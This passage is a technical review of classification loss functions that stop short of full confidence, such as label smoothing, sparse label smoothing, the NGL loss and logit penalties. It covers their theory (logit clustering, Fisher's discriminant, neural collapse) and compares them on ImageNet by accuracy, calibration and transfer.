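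Absolute cross-entropy is closer to flooding. Since $|\log(\varphi_1 p)| = |-\log p - \log \varphi_1|$, it is the flooding loss with a flood level of $\log 1.1 = 0.095$, applied to each example separately and without the added constant. Because it treats examples separately, it never pushes down examples the network has not yet learned, which ordinary flooding can do. But the pull jumps from 0.09 to −0.09 at the optimum instead of passing smoothly through zero. Raymond warns that this can make training unstable and harm generalisation.

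As further evidence, Raymond plots the last hidden layer of AlexNet networks trained on CIFAR-10. The classes form tighter and better separated clusters with either $\varphi_1 = 1.1$ or label smoothing than with cross-entropy. The plots are two-dimensional projections, so they are suggestive at best.

### Sparse label smoothing

Raymond then designed a smooth loss that imitates label smoothing more closely but uses only the correct-class probability. Ordinary label smoothing needs $\log p_k$ for every class. Raymond's version assumes that the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, which gives

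$$L = -\Bigl(1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{K}\Bigr)\log p \;-\; \frac{\alpha(K-1)}{K}\,\log\frac{1-p}{K-1}$$

Differentiating this gives a pull on the correct logit of $1 - \alpha + \alpha/K - p$, which is exactly the pull of label smoothing, even when the wrong classes have unequal probabilities.

The two losses treat the wrong logits differently. Take ten classes with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $p = 0.91$, and suppose one wrong class has a probability of 0.08 while the other eight share 0.01. Label smoothing pushes the logit of the 0.08 class down by 0.07 and raises each of the other eight by about 0.009. Sparse label smoothing doesn't change any of them, because $p$ is already at its optimum. It limits confidence without pushing the wrong classes towards equal probability, much as Label Smoothing++ does with a learned target.

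The example suggests that the error from the equal-shares assumption matters. Raymond calls the assumption crude but considers the error harmless because it affects only a term that was already an approximation. However, Müller and colleagues traced the tight, evenly spaced clusters of label smoothing to its equal treatment of the wrong classes, which this loss does not enforce.

The advantage of the sparse version is speed. After the softmax, ordinary label smoothing takes time and memory proportional to the number of classes, whereas the sparse version takes a fixed amount. Raymond timed both on batches of 100 random examples with between 3 and 10,000 classes and found the sparse version significantly faster. The softmax still processes every logit, so the total time and memory the output layer needs still grow with the number of classes.

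### The NGL loss on ImageNet

Akhmedova and Körber (2024), in *Next Generation Loss Function for Image Classification*, ran five tree-based searches that differed in how they scored candidates. The most successful loss, which they call NGL, came from a search that trained an Inception network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST and counted how often each candidate beat cross-entropy. Its formula is

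$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Bigl(e^{\,2.4092 - p_k(1+y_k)} - \cos(\cos(\sin p_k))\Bigr)$$

Most of NGL's effect comes from its exponential term. At first this term falls twice as steeply for the correct class as for the others, because $1 + y_k$ is 2 for the correct class and 1 elsewhere, but it also flattens out sooner. With two classes the loss is lowest at $p = 0.57$, with ten at about 0.39, and with 1,000 at about 0.36. Baikal's optimum with 1,000 classes is only 0.03, because its logarithms penalise any probability close to zero. NGL has no such term, so its limit on confidence depends much less on the number of classes.

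Akhmedova and Körber trained four networks on ImageNet with each loss. They combined cross-entropy with label smoothing and a weight penalty, a baseline that the TaylorGLO papers lack. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Network | Cross-entropy with label smoothing | Focal loss | NGL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 76.55 | 75.68 | 78.38 |
| ResNet-152 | 76.92 | 76.06 | 78.99 |
| Swin-T | 81.19 | 77.68 | 81.25 |
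| Swin-S | 83.1 | 79.16 | 83.0 |

NGL raised accuracy by about two points on the residual networks but not on the Swin transformers. Akhmedova and Körber used the same settings for every loss, so the residual networks may simply have been less well tuned for cross-entropy. The originally published accuracies for the two residual networks, 78.25% and 78.57%, were close to the NGL results, but those evaluations averaged predictions over ten crops of each image, which usually raises accuracy.

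On seven smaller datasets, NGL was on average 2.1% more accurate than cross-entropy in relative terms. Most of the gain came from PCam (tissue images, 7.1%) and Caltech 101 (everyday objects, 5.0%). On CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST and a set of malaria images, the difference was at most 0.3%.

Akhmedova and Körber attribute NGL's success to its rise near $p = 1$, which discourages overconfidence. They point out that the only one of their five losses that falls all the way to $p = 1$ gave the worst results on the small datasets. But a minimum below $p = 1$ was not enough to make a loss work well, since another of the five has its minimum at 0.61 for two classes, close to NGL's, and failed to train ResNet-101 to a reasonable accuracy on ImageNet.

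## How a best output short of certainty changes what the classifier learns

Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi show in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* that, for linear classifiers, a loss with a finite optimum changes the direction of the weights as well as scaling down the logits. Training pushes every example towards the same logit instead of maximising the margin, which can make the classifier more or less accurate. Scaling down the logits alone, as temperature scaling does, would change the classifier's confidence but not its accuracy.

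### Logit clustering

Take two classes, a single weight vector $w$ and inputs $x$ already multiplied by their labels, as in the maximum-margin theorem. The lead of the correct class is $z = w \cdot x$, and $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Beck and colleagues study losses of the form

$$\ell(z) = (1-\alpha)\log(1 + e^{-z}) + \alpha f(z)$$

where $f$ is convex and symmetric around zero. Label smoothing is one such loss, but most of their simulations use $f(z) = z^2$. For any $\alpha$ above zero, the loss has a single lowest point $z^*$. Two-class label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ puts it at 2.9, where $p = 0.95$. The quadratic penalty is much stricter, with a best $p$ of 0.66 for $\alpha = 0.2$ and 0.58 for $\alpha = 0.4$.

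Under cross-entropy, a lead of 10 is always better than a lead of 3, but if $z^*$ is 2.9 it is much worse, so training pushes every example's lead toward 2.9. A linear classifier can rarely give every example exactly that lead, so the best $w$ gathers the leads tightly around $z^*$, which Beck and colleagues call logit clustering. All the training examples influence this $w$, whereas the maximum-margin separator depends only on those nearest the boundary.

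In a simulation with 2,000 examples and 1,400 features, the leads kept moving outwards under cross-entropy but gathered around $z^*$ with the penalty. The test examples clustered less tightly than the training examples because training had found a direction in which the noise in the training sample happened to cancel, and the noise in new data does not cancel in that direction. Müller and colleagues saw a similar difference in a deep network trained with label smoothing on CIFAR-100, where a cluster that was very tight on the training images was more spread out on the validation images.

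A classifier can still have a margin even if training stops maximising it. Hu and colleagues prove that when there is a gap between the classes, very wide two-layer networks trained with squared error keep their decision boundary at least a fixed distance from the data.

### Why clustering leads to Fisher's discriminant

Fisher's linear discriminant (1936) finds the direction in which the class means are furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. Beck and colleagues prove that logit clustering selects this direction when the data are Gaussian.

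Suppose $x$ has mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The lead $z$ is then Gaussian too, with mean $w \cdot \mu$ and variance $w^\top \Sigma w$, and the expected loss depends only on these two numbers. Because the loss is convex, more spread around the same mean can only raise it. Lengthening $w$ multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor, so their ratio $r$, the standard deviation divided by the mean, depends only on the direction of $w$. Now compare two directions with different ratios. For any length of $w$ in the direction with the larger $r$, some length in the other direction gives the same mean with less spread, and therefore a lower loss. The best direction must have the smallest $r$, which is Fisher's criterion, and the solution is

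$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

As a two-dimensional example, take $\mu = (1, 1)$ and independent features with standard deviations of 1 and 2. Fisher's formula divides each mean by its variance, which gives the direction $(1, 0.25)$, or equivalently $(4, 1)$. The table compares this direction with two alternatives under the loss $(z-a)^2$, where $a$ is the target. The loss column uses the length that minimises the loss for each direction.

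| Direction of $w$ | Mean lead | Standard deviation | Ratio $r$ | Lowest loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$, both features equally | 2 | 2.24 | 1.12 | $0.56\,a^2$ | 81.4% |
| $(1, 0)$, first feature only | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | $0.50\,a^2$ | 84.1% |
| $(4, 1)$, Fisher's direction | 5 | 4.47 | 0.89 | $0.44\,a^2$ | 86.8% |

The argument in this proof also gives plain cross-entropy Fisher's direction when data is unlimited, because cross-entropy is convex and, since Gaussian classes overlap, has its minimum at finite weights. The two kinds of loss differ on a finite training set that a linear classifier can separate, because training with cross-entropy then moves the classifier towards the maximum-margin separator. For finite samples, Beck and colleagues prove the Fisher result only for a quadratic loss with more examples than features, and their formula uses the sample mean and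 covariance.

### Why the strength of the penalty matters little

In the table, changing the target $a$ multiplies every loss by the same factor, so the best direction for $w$ stays the same and only its length changes. The best weights are $(4a/9,\ a/9)$, or $(1.33, 0.33)$ for a target of 3 and twice that for a target of 6. Accuracy depends only on the direction, so it is the same for both targets.

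Other losses with a finite optimum are roughly quadratic near their lowest point. If the leads cluster there, the direction should depend little on the penalty's formula or strength. Beck and colleagues tested this with 1,500 examples, 1,000 features, and noise with more extreme values than Gaussian noise has. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to a small positive value changed the direction abruptly. Raising it further changed the direction only slightly, especially when the noise was close to Gaussian, but kept changing the length of the weights.

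The approximation can fail. In an example with three data points, Beck and colleagues raised the target of a quadratic loss from 2 to 6, and the direction stayed exactly the same. When they instead added a term that penalises only negative leads, the direction visibly changed.

Cross-entropy has no minimum on separable data, so even a penalty that barely alters the loss determines where training ends. This causes the abrupt change at $\alpha = 0$. As a quadratic logit penalty becomes weaker, the solution approaches the direction that maximises the ratio of the smallest lead to the root-mean-square lead. This ratio reaches its upper limit of 1 only when all the leads are equal. The maximum-margin separator instead maximises the ratio of the smallest lead to the length of $w$.

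### When the signal has no noise

The change of direction matters most when a dataset has many uninformative features. In the model that Beck and colleagues analyse, the first feature carries the label. This feature multiplied by the label equals 1 plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma_f$. The other $d-1$ features are only noise, with standard deviation $\sigma_n$, and there are $N$ training examples.

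Suppose $\sigma_f = 0$, so the first feature is always 1, and the three training examples are $(1,1)$, $(1,2)$ and $(1,3)$, where the noise in the second feature happens to be positive. The maximum-margin separator points along $(1,1)$, because the second feature raises every lead. It therefore misclassifies a new example at $(1,-2)$. A loss with a finite optimum reaches its lowest value only at $w = (z^*, 0)$, which gives all three examples a lead of exactly $z^*$. These weights classify every new example correctly.

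The same reasoning works for any number of features below the number of examples. With more features than examples, many weight vectors give every training example a lead of $z^*$, and most of them use the noise. Accuracy therefore stays perfect up to $d/N = 1$. With cross-entropy, it stays perfect only up to $1/2$ in large datasets. Below $1/2$, any direction within the noise features lowers at least one example's lead, so using it would narrow the margin. Above $1/2$, some direction raises every lead, as the second feature did in the small example.

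With a weak penalty, training reaches the good solution only after a delay, as in the grokking pattern described earlier. Beck and colleagues ran 200,000 training steps with $d/N = 0.7$ and a signal one-tenth the size of the noise. The classifier overfitted without a penalty, while with one its test loss rose before it fell. The weakest penalty, $\alpha = 0.001$, has its optimum at $p = 0.99$. Until the leads get that high, the loss behaves almost like cross-entropy, and training moves toward the maximum-margin separator. In this model, a limit of 0.99 eventually gives the same accuracy as a limit of 0.66, so a very low best output such as Baikal's is not needed, though it could still help when training is short.

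Weight decay does not extend the threshold in this way. The average of $z^2$ over the training set is $w^\top M w$, where $M$ is the average of $x x^\top$, so the logit penalty most heavily penalises weights on features that vary a lot, whereas weight decay penalises all weights at the same rate. In Beck and colleagues' simulation with weight decay, accuracy stayed below 100% for ratios between $1/2$ and 1, but they show this for only one strength.

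### When the penalty makes accuracy worse

With noise in the signal, the penalty no longer guarantees perfect accuracy, but it still makes accuracy independent of $\sigma_n$ as long as $d < N$. If the noise features double in size, training can halve their weights. Every lead is then the same as before, and so are the loss and the accuracy. For a quadratic loss with large $d$ and $N$, a standard calculation gives

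$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{1 - d/N}}{\sigma_f\sqrt{1 + (d/N)\,\sigma_f^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. With $\sigma_f = 0.5$, a classifier that used only the first feature would be right 97.7% of the time. The formula gives 93% at $d/N = 0.4$ and 84% at $d/N = 0.7$. For any $\sigma_f$ above zero, accuracy falls to 50% as $d/N$ approaches 1, so the perfect accuracy of the previous case depends on a signal with no noise at all.

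Without the penalty, the size of the noise features matters, because maximising the margin keeps the weight vector short. At $d/N = 0.7$, large noise features can separate the training data with small weights, so the classifier ignores the signal and its accuracy falls towards 50% as $\sigma_n$ grows. Small noise features would need large weights, so the maximum-margin separator relies on them less. The logit penalty doesn't depend on the size of the weights, so a classifier trained with it uses small noise features as readily as large ones, and the penalty lowers accuracy when the noise features are small.

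For each $\sigma_f$, Beck and colleagues find the value of $\sigma_n$ at which the accuracies with and without the penalty cross, and draw a phase diagram of where the penalty helps and where it hurts. At $d/N = 0.4$ the boundary has a different shape, because the noise alone can no longer separate the training data and accuracy without the penalty levels off above 50%. A finite optimum therefore does not always improve accuracy. The diagrams compare the penalty only with no regularisation, so they don't show whether well-tuned weight decay or early stopping would do as well.

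### A test on real image features

The theory covers linear classifiers, and its only test on real images also uses one. Beck and colleagues used ResNet-18, an 18-layer network already trained on ImageNet, to turn each CIFAR-10 picture into 512 features. They then trained a linear classifier on these frozen features, with 1,000 pictures for training and 9,000 for testing, so $d/N$ was just above $1/2$.

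Accuracy rose sharply once the penalty was switched on, then levelled off as the penalty became stronger. Accuracy varied more at small $\alpha$, which Beck and colleagues attribute to the features not being Gaussian. When they artificially enlarged the part of each feature vector that does not distinguish the class means, accuracy dropped substantially without the penalty and much less with it. Both results fit the theory. But the network was frozen, so the experiments could not test how the loss would affect the features themselves, which they name as the main open problem.

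### The Baikal loss meets the Gaussian condition

For two classes, the Baikal loss in terms of the lead $z$ is

$$L_{\text{Baikal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + e^{-z}\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(2 + 2\cosh z)$$

The Gaussian proof by Beck and colleagues requires only a convex loss with a single minimum at a positive lead. Binary Baikal meets these conditions, although it contains an exponential where the form they start from has cross-entropy. Its second derivative, $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-z} + p(1-p)$, is always positive, and its minimum is at a positive lead, where $p = 0.71$. The Gaussian result therefore applies to binary Baikal, and so does the argument for perfect accuracy up to $d/N = 1$. The same holds for BaikalCMA, which combines the same two terms with different positive weights.

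On data that are not Gaussian, Baikal should give weights further from Fisher's direction than label smoothing does. Its second derivative is 0.41 at the minimum but 3.8 at a lead of $-2$, so it is far from quadratic when some examples are badly fitted. A few outliers or wrong labels could then change the direction of the weights a lot. Label smoothing's second derivative never exceeds 0.25.

The theory gives Baikal a plausible way to improve accuracy, but it may not explain the MNIST results, which came from networks that had ten classes and learned their own features. The last hidden layer had 1,024 units, so $d/N$ for the output layer was about 0.02 on the full training set and 0.37 on the smallest one. Both are below $1/2$, where even cross-entropy would ignore pure noise features, so the shifted threshold is an unlikely explanation even if we treat the learned features as fixed.

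### Neural collapse

In a deep network, training can cluster the logits by moving the features as well as by turning the last layer's weights. Papyan, Han and Donoho studied the features late in training in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020). They trained three types of network on seven datasets with cross-entropy, and continued after the training error reached zero. The features of each class shrank towards their class mean. The class means became equally spaced and as far apart as possible, so three class means would form an equilateral triangle. The last layer's weight vectors lined up with the class means, and the network came to choose the class with the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues call this combination neural collapse.

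Since it occurs under cross-entropy, tight clustering does not require a loss with a finite optimum. Weight decay can supply the optimum instead. Guo, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing*, solve a simplified model in which training chooses each example's features freely, subject to penalties on the features and the last layer. Written as a correct-class probability, their solution is

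$$p = 1 - \Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Bigr)(\alpha + c)$$

where $\alpha$ is the smoothing strength and $c$ grows with the penalties. The two simply add up, so extra weight decay lowers the best output exactly as extra label smoothing does. In the linear model of Beck and colleagues, weight decay could not replace the logit penalty, because the features were fixed.

Squared error leads to the same arrangement, through something close to Fisher's discriminant. For fixed features, the last layer that minimises squared error multiplies the class means by an inverse covariance matrix, much as Fisher's formula does. Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, trained networks on five image datasets and found that, from early in training, their deviation from this solution contributed almost nothing to the loss. The class means spread out first, and the clusters tightened later.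 Once each class has collapsed to a point and the points are equally spaced, Fisher's discriminant and the maximum-margin separator no longer differ on the training set, because both choose the nearest class mean.

Zhou, You and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Losses Created Equal*, prove in a similar simplified model that cross-entropy, label smoothing and focal loss all have collapsed solutions as their only global minima. They also trained a double-width 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 800 epochs with each of these losses and with squared error. All four trained networks collapsed and had nearly the same test accuracy. The losses differed more when the network was narrower or training was shorter. They conclude that one loss beats another only when training stops before reaching the common solution. If so, an accuracy gain like Baikal's may reflect how quickly the loss trains a network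 more than the solution it would eventually reach.

Guo, Ross and colleagues did find a difference when they trained smaller networks for 800 epochs without data augmentation. Label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.05$ gave a lower test error than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, another set of small photographs. Networks trained with label smoothing also collapsed faster and further. When the clusters were equally tight under both losses, label smoothing had spaced the classes more evenly. Test error changed little for $\alpha$ between 0.02 and 0.8, while the weights and features kept shrinking as $\alpha$ grew. Beck and colleagues predict this pattern for linear classifiers, and here it appears in networks that learn their own features.

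Guo, Ross and colleagues are less convincing on overfitting. They argue that overly tight clusters are a sign of overfitting and that the improvement in accuracy comes from the even spacing. But label smoothing produced both the tighter clusters and the lower test error, so the experiments cannot separate the two effects. The calibration results fit their view better. After temperature scaling, label smoothing had the higher calibration error on all three datasets, for example 6.5% against 5.6% on CIFAR-100. They suggest that misclassified test images also end up close to the mean of the wrong class, which makes the network confident about them.

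A finite optimum does not always produce collapse. *Neural Collapse with Normalized Features* (2022) fixes the length of the features and multiplies the logits by a constant. With label smoothing and a large enough constant, the best solution is no longer collapsed, probably because fully separating the classes would raise the correct logit further above the others than is optimal for the smoothed target.

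Even complete collapse on the training set is weak evidence of how a network will perform on new data. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that an 18-layer network collapsed on the CIFAR-10 training images but not on the test images. Larger training sets made the test features cluster more tightly and the training features less tightly. They also point out that a network could collapse perfectly on its training set and still guess at random on new examples, and that networks trained for less than one pass over the data can generalise well without collapsing. A network can place a mislabelled picture in the cluster of its wrong label, so tight clusters are compatible with memorisation. Collapse and generalisation are more closely linked when the classes are far apart. For such data, Wu and Mondelli (2025),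 in *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model*, prove that a three-layer network trained with squared error can reach within-class collapse and a vanishing test loss together.

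## Comparisons on the same networks: accuracy, training fit, calibration and transfer

The most thorough test of whether changing the loss reduces overfitting in a full-sized network is by Kornblith and colleagues, who trained a 50-layer network on ImageNet with nine objectives. Seven of the eight alternatives to plain cross-entropy raised accuracy by 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points. But one of the two most accurate objectives has no finite optimum, and combining methods added almost nothing. The more accurate networks also had features less useful for recognising new classes.

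### What a fair comparison needs

A new loss usually has a strength parameter to tune. If cross-entropy is run with its default settings, the comparison partly measures the effect of tuning, as happened with TaylorGLO on AllCNN-C.

The stopping rule also matters, because networks train at different speeds under different losses. Hui and Belkin stopped each cross-entropy run once validation accuracy had not improved for five consecutive epochs. They then trained with squared error under two protocols, one with the same stopping rule and one with the number of epochs that cross-entropy had needed. The first protocol compares the best each loss can do, and the second compares the losses over the same number of epochs, which favours cross-entropy.

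Detecting small gains also requires repeated runs. In Kornblith and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of networks trained with the same objective had a standard deviation of up to 0.2 points. With one run per loss, the difference in accuracy between two losses could have a standard deviation of almost 0.3 points, which is half of a typical gain. Averaging eight runs per loss reduces this to 0.1 points.

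Testing whether a loss reduces overfitting requires training accuracy as well as test accuracy. A regulariser in the usual sense reduces fit to the training set somewhat but improves accuracy on new data. A loss that improves both is probably a better optimisation target. If both get worse, the network is underfitting.

### Nine objectives on ImageNet

Kornblith and colleagues compared plain cross-entropy with label smoothing, the logit penalty, logit normalisation, squared error, dropout before the last layer, an extra weight penalty on the last layer, and two losses not yet described here. Sigmoid cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

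$$L = -z_y + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log(1 + e^{z_k}), \qquad \text{pull} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{z_y}}$$

The pull is positive for every finite $z_y$, so this loss, like cross-entropy, never stops pushing $z_y$ up. Cosine softmax computes each logit as the cosine of the angle between the image's feature vector and the class's weight vector, divided by a temperature $\tau$, plus a bias for the class. Longer feature or weight vectors therefore cannot raise the logits.

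They held out 50,046 training images to choose each objective's strength and stopping epoch, generally with three runs per setting. They then trained eight networks per objective on the full training set and tested them on ImageNet's official validation set. The chosen stopping point ranged from 146 epochs for cross-entropy to 196 for squared error. For squared error, they found settings that worked better than those Hui and Belkin had suggested. They tuned the losses thoroughly, but used the same learning-rate schedule and basic weight penalty for all nine objectives.

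The table gives accuracies in per cent. The last column is the generalisation gap.

| Objective | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0 | 93.6 | 16.6 |
| Label smoothing | 77.6 | 93.6 | 16.0 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9 | 93.2 | 15.3 |
| Extra last-layer weight penalty | 77.7 | 91.6 | 13.9 |
| Dropout | 77.5 | 92.3 | 14.8 |
| Logit penalty | 77.7 | 93.0 | 15.3 |
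| Logit normalisation | 77.8 | 92.9 | 15.1 |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9 | 92.5 | 14.6 |
| Squared error | 77.2 | 91.7 | 14.5 |

Every alternative has a smaller gap between training and test accuracy than cross-entropy, but for different reasons. Squared error narrows the gap by 2.1 points, of which 1.9 come from lower training accuracy. Its gain in test accuracy was not statistically significant, and the correct class was among its five highest outputs less often than with cross-entropy (92.8% against 93.4%). Label smoothing narrows the gap by only 0.6 points, all from better test accuracy. The extra weight penalty has the smallest gap, lowering training accuracy by 2.0 points and raising test accuracy by 0.7.

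Six of the seven objectives that improved test accuracy therefore behave as regularisers should, with label smoothing the exception. Kornblith and colleagues also plotted test accuracy against training accuracy throughout training. At the same training accuracy, networks trained with the alternative objectives had higher test accuracy than those trained with plain cross-entropy. This is stronger evidence than the final gap between training and test accuracy, because a loss can narrow that gap merely by fitting the training set less.

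### The position of the optimum does not predict accuracy

If the gains came from stopping the growth of the logits early, objectives with a strict limit should behave differently from those with a loose limit or none. With 1,000 classes, the label smoothing loss at $\alpha = 0.1$ is lowest at $p = 0.90$. For the logit penalty, the formula from the earlier section puts the lowest loss at a $p$ between 0.983 and 0.999 over the range of strengths that Kornblith and colleagues considered. Their range for logit normalisation allows $p$ to reach at least 0.9999, and sigmoid cross-entropy has no limit. Test accuracy is 77.6% with label smoothing, 77.7% with the logit penalty, 77.8% with logit normalisation and 77.9% with sigmoid cross-entropy.

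The differences are too small to suggest that a looser limit is better, but they are evidence against a network needing a strict one. For objectives with a finite optimum, the insensitivity to the limit fits the theory of Beck and colleagues, in which the strength of the penalty hardly matters. That theory does not explain the result for sigmoid cross-entropy, which must improve accuracy in some other way. One difference is that ordinary cross-entropy depends only on the gaps between logits, whereas the sigmoid version also fixes their absolute level.

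The extra weight penalty is also hard to classify as explicit or implicit regularisation. It is an explicit term in the loss, but a network with batch normalisation (layers that rescale their inputs) can offset smaller last-layer weights by enlarging its features. Kornblith and colleagues point out that if the rescaling parameters carry no penalty, as in their networks, the extra term has no explicit regularising effect and acts only by changing how training proceeds. Tuning this one extra setting still raised cross-entropy's accuracy by 0.7 points, which was most of the advantage of the best losses.

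As a check, they trained three Inception v3 networks per objective. They kept the strengths chosen for ResNet-50 and selected only a new stopping epoch. Cross-entropy reached 78.6% accuracy, the seven successful alternatives 78.8% to 79.1%, and squared error 77.7%. The gains were roughly half as large as on ResNet-50, perhaps because they did not retune the strengths.

### Combining methods

If two methods limit overfitting in different ways, using both should help more than using either alone. Kornblith and colleagues tested this by adding dropout, the logit penalty or one of the normalisations to label smoothing, sigmoid cross-entropy and cosine softmax. They report the highest accuracy reached on the held-out images at any point in training, averaged over three runs. These images are easier than the official validation set, so the figures are higher than those above.

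Plain cross-entropy reached 79.9% accuracy, label smoothing reached 80.4%, and sigmoid cross-entropy and cosine softmax both reached 80.6%. The best combination, cosine softmax with light dropout, reached 80.7%. Label smoothing combined with dropout or the logit penalty never exceeded 80.4%. Kornblith and colleagues infer that the objectives improve accuracy through similar mechanisms. This agrees with the translation results of Pereyra and colleagues, in which new regularisers added almost nothing to dropout.

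AutoAugment, a data augmentation method that applies a learned set of distortions to the training images, raised the accuracy of cross-entropy from 77.0% to 77.7% and that of the three alternative losses by 0.4 to 0.6 points. The alternatives therefore kept most of their advantage. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, reduced that advantage more. It raised cross-entropy to 78.0%, the same as the logit penalty with Mixup, while sigmoid cross-entropy and cosine softmax stayed 0.5 and 0.4 points ahead. The larger reduction is understandable, since a blended label is already a target short of certainty.

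They also trained about twice as long with AutoAugment. Cross-entropy then scored 77.9%, the logit penalty 78.6%, cosine softmax 78.7% and sigmoid cross-entropy 78.9%. The differences did not shrink. Zhou, You and colleagues argue that losses differ only when training stops too soon, which might suggest that longer training would narrow the gaps, but their argument concerns networks that fit their training set completely. These networks were far from doing so even with less augmentation.

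Networks with similar accuracy still made different mistakes depending on their training objective. When two networks both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong class more often if they shared an objective. Kornblith and colleagues could also identify which loss a network was trained with from its predictions. These differences had little practical value, since an ensemble that mixed objectives was hardly more accurate than one of eight networks trained with the same objective.

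### Calibration

To measure calibration, Kornblith and colleagues trained three more networks for each objective without the held-out images and used those images to choose a temperature. They give no figures for squared error.

| Objective | Calibration error, before → after scaling (%) | Test loss, before → after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 7.3 → 2.7 | 0.981 → 0.917 |
| Label smoothing | 1.6 → 4.4 | 0.947 → 0.941 |
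| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 4.4 → 1.9 | 0.944 → 0.914 |
| Extra last-layer weight penalty | 8.1 → 3.8 | 0.976 → 0.908 |
| Dropout | 7.4 → 3.1 | 0.971 → 0.905 |
| Logit penalty | 9.0 → 5.5 | 1.041 → 0.995 |
| Logit normalisation | 6.9 → 4.9 | 0.965 → 0.949 |
| Cosine softmax | 6.6 → 4.3 | 0.912 → 0.895 |

Before temperature scaling, label smoothing is by far the best calibrated. After scaling, only sigmoid cross-entropy has a lower calibration error than plain cross-entropy. Label smoothing's error rises because the temperature was chosen to minimise the loss on held-out images, which need not minimise the calibration error. The logit penalty is the worst calibrated both before and after scaling, although it has a finite optimum and improves accuracy, so limiting the logits does not guarantee good calibration.

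After scaling, cosine softmax, dropout and the extra weight penalty lower the test loss by about 0.01 to 0.02. Sigmoid cross-entropy matches the baseline within the margin of error. The three objectives that restrain the logits most directly (label smoothing, the logit penalty and logit normalisation) raise the loss by 0.02 to 0.08. Networks trained with these three make fewer mistakes than a rescaled cross-entropy network but give worse probabilities, so the evidence on whether they reduce overfitting is mixed.

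### Class separation

The objectives also changed the features from which the last layer computes its logits. Kornblith and colleagues measured how tightly these features cluster with an index of class separation:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar{d}_{\text{within}}}{\bar{d}_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $\bar{d}_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) between two images of the same class, and $\bar{d}_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all pairs, with every class weighted equally. If the average distance is 0.3 within classes and 0.5 over all pairs, the index is 0.4. The index would be 1 if every class shrank to a single direction.

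All eight alternatives to cross-entropy raised the index. It was 0.35 for cross-entropy, 0.42 for label smoothing, 0.64 for cosine softmax and 0.85 for squared error. Under cross-entropy the index peaked early in training and then fell, whereas under the other objectives it levelled off or kept rising. The ImageNet networks still misclassified 6% of training images, so they had not reached the stage at which neural collapse sets in under cross-entropy.

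More separation does not always mean more accuracy, as squared error shows. Cosine softmax gives a cleaner test, because changing $\tau$ changes the separation without changing the type of loss. Raising $\tau$ from 0.01 to 0.04 increased the separation index from 0.24 to 0.56 and accuracy from 74.9% to 77.6%. Raising it to 0.08 increased the index to 0.77 but left accuracy unchanged. Some increase in separation therefore accompanies the gains from a better loss, but stronger data augmentation improved accuracy with almost no change in separation.

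Kornblith and colleagues compared activations layer by layer and found that networks trained with different objectives had learned similar features through roughly the first two-thirds of their layers. The layer just before the logits differed most. With cross-entropy, 93% of its activations were above zero, compared with fewer than 25% with logit normalisation, cosine softmax and squared error.

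### The cost for new classes

Tight clusters lose differences within a class that another task may need. Kornblith and colleagues froze the ImageNet networks and trained a linear classifier on their features for each of eight other datasets. They also fine-tuned the whole networks on the same datasets, with separately tuned learning rates and weight penalties. The table gives accuracies in per cent for three of the frozen results and the average over all eight datasets after fine-tuning.

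| Objective | Class separation | Food, frozen | Cars, frozen | Pets, frozen | Average, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.35 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 92.0 | 86.2 |
| Label smoothing | 0.42 | 72.7 | 54.8 | 92.9 | 86.3 |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 0.43 | 73.4 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 86.3 |
| Dropout | 0.46 | 72.6 | 54.7 | 92.6 | 86.4 |
| Logit normalisation | 0.52 | 66.3 | 45.4 | 92.0 | 85.2 |
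| Extra last-layer weight penalty | 0.57 | 70.6 | 50.3 | 92.4 | 86.4 |
| Logit penalty | 0.60 | 68.1 | 48.3 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
| Cosine softmax | 0.64 | 62.0 | 36.7 | 91.1 | 85.1 |
| Squared error | 0.85 | 39.8 | 15.3 | 84.7 | 85.6 |

With frozen features, cross-entropy was best or tied for best on every dataset except the pets dataset. Across the nine objectives, the rank correlation between class separation and average frozen accuracy was −0.93. The drops in frozen accuracy were much larger than the gains on ImageNet. Label smoothing, for example, gained 0.6 points on ImageNet but lost 5.5 on cars. When the test set was large enough to show differences, cross-entropy features also did best on chest X-rays in four of five conditions and tied for best in the fifth.

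The pets dataset explains the pattern, because 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes, and tight clusters help with classes the network was trained on. Kornblith and colleagues confirmed this by discarding the last layer and relearning the ImageNet classes from 40,000 images, and this time the cross-entropy features did worst. The researchers describe the tightly clustered features as overfitted to the pretraining classes rather than to the training images. This is a fourth sense of overfitting, which the usual test set cannot reveal because it contains the same classes as the training set. The alternatives also did slightly better than cross-entropy on new kinds of images of the same classes. On ImageNet-V2, a later re-creation of the test set, cross-entropy scored 65.0% and the others 65.3% to 65.9%.

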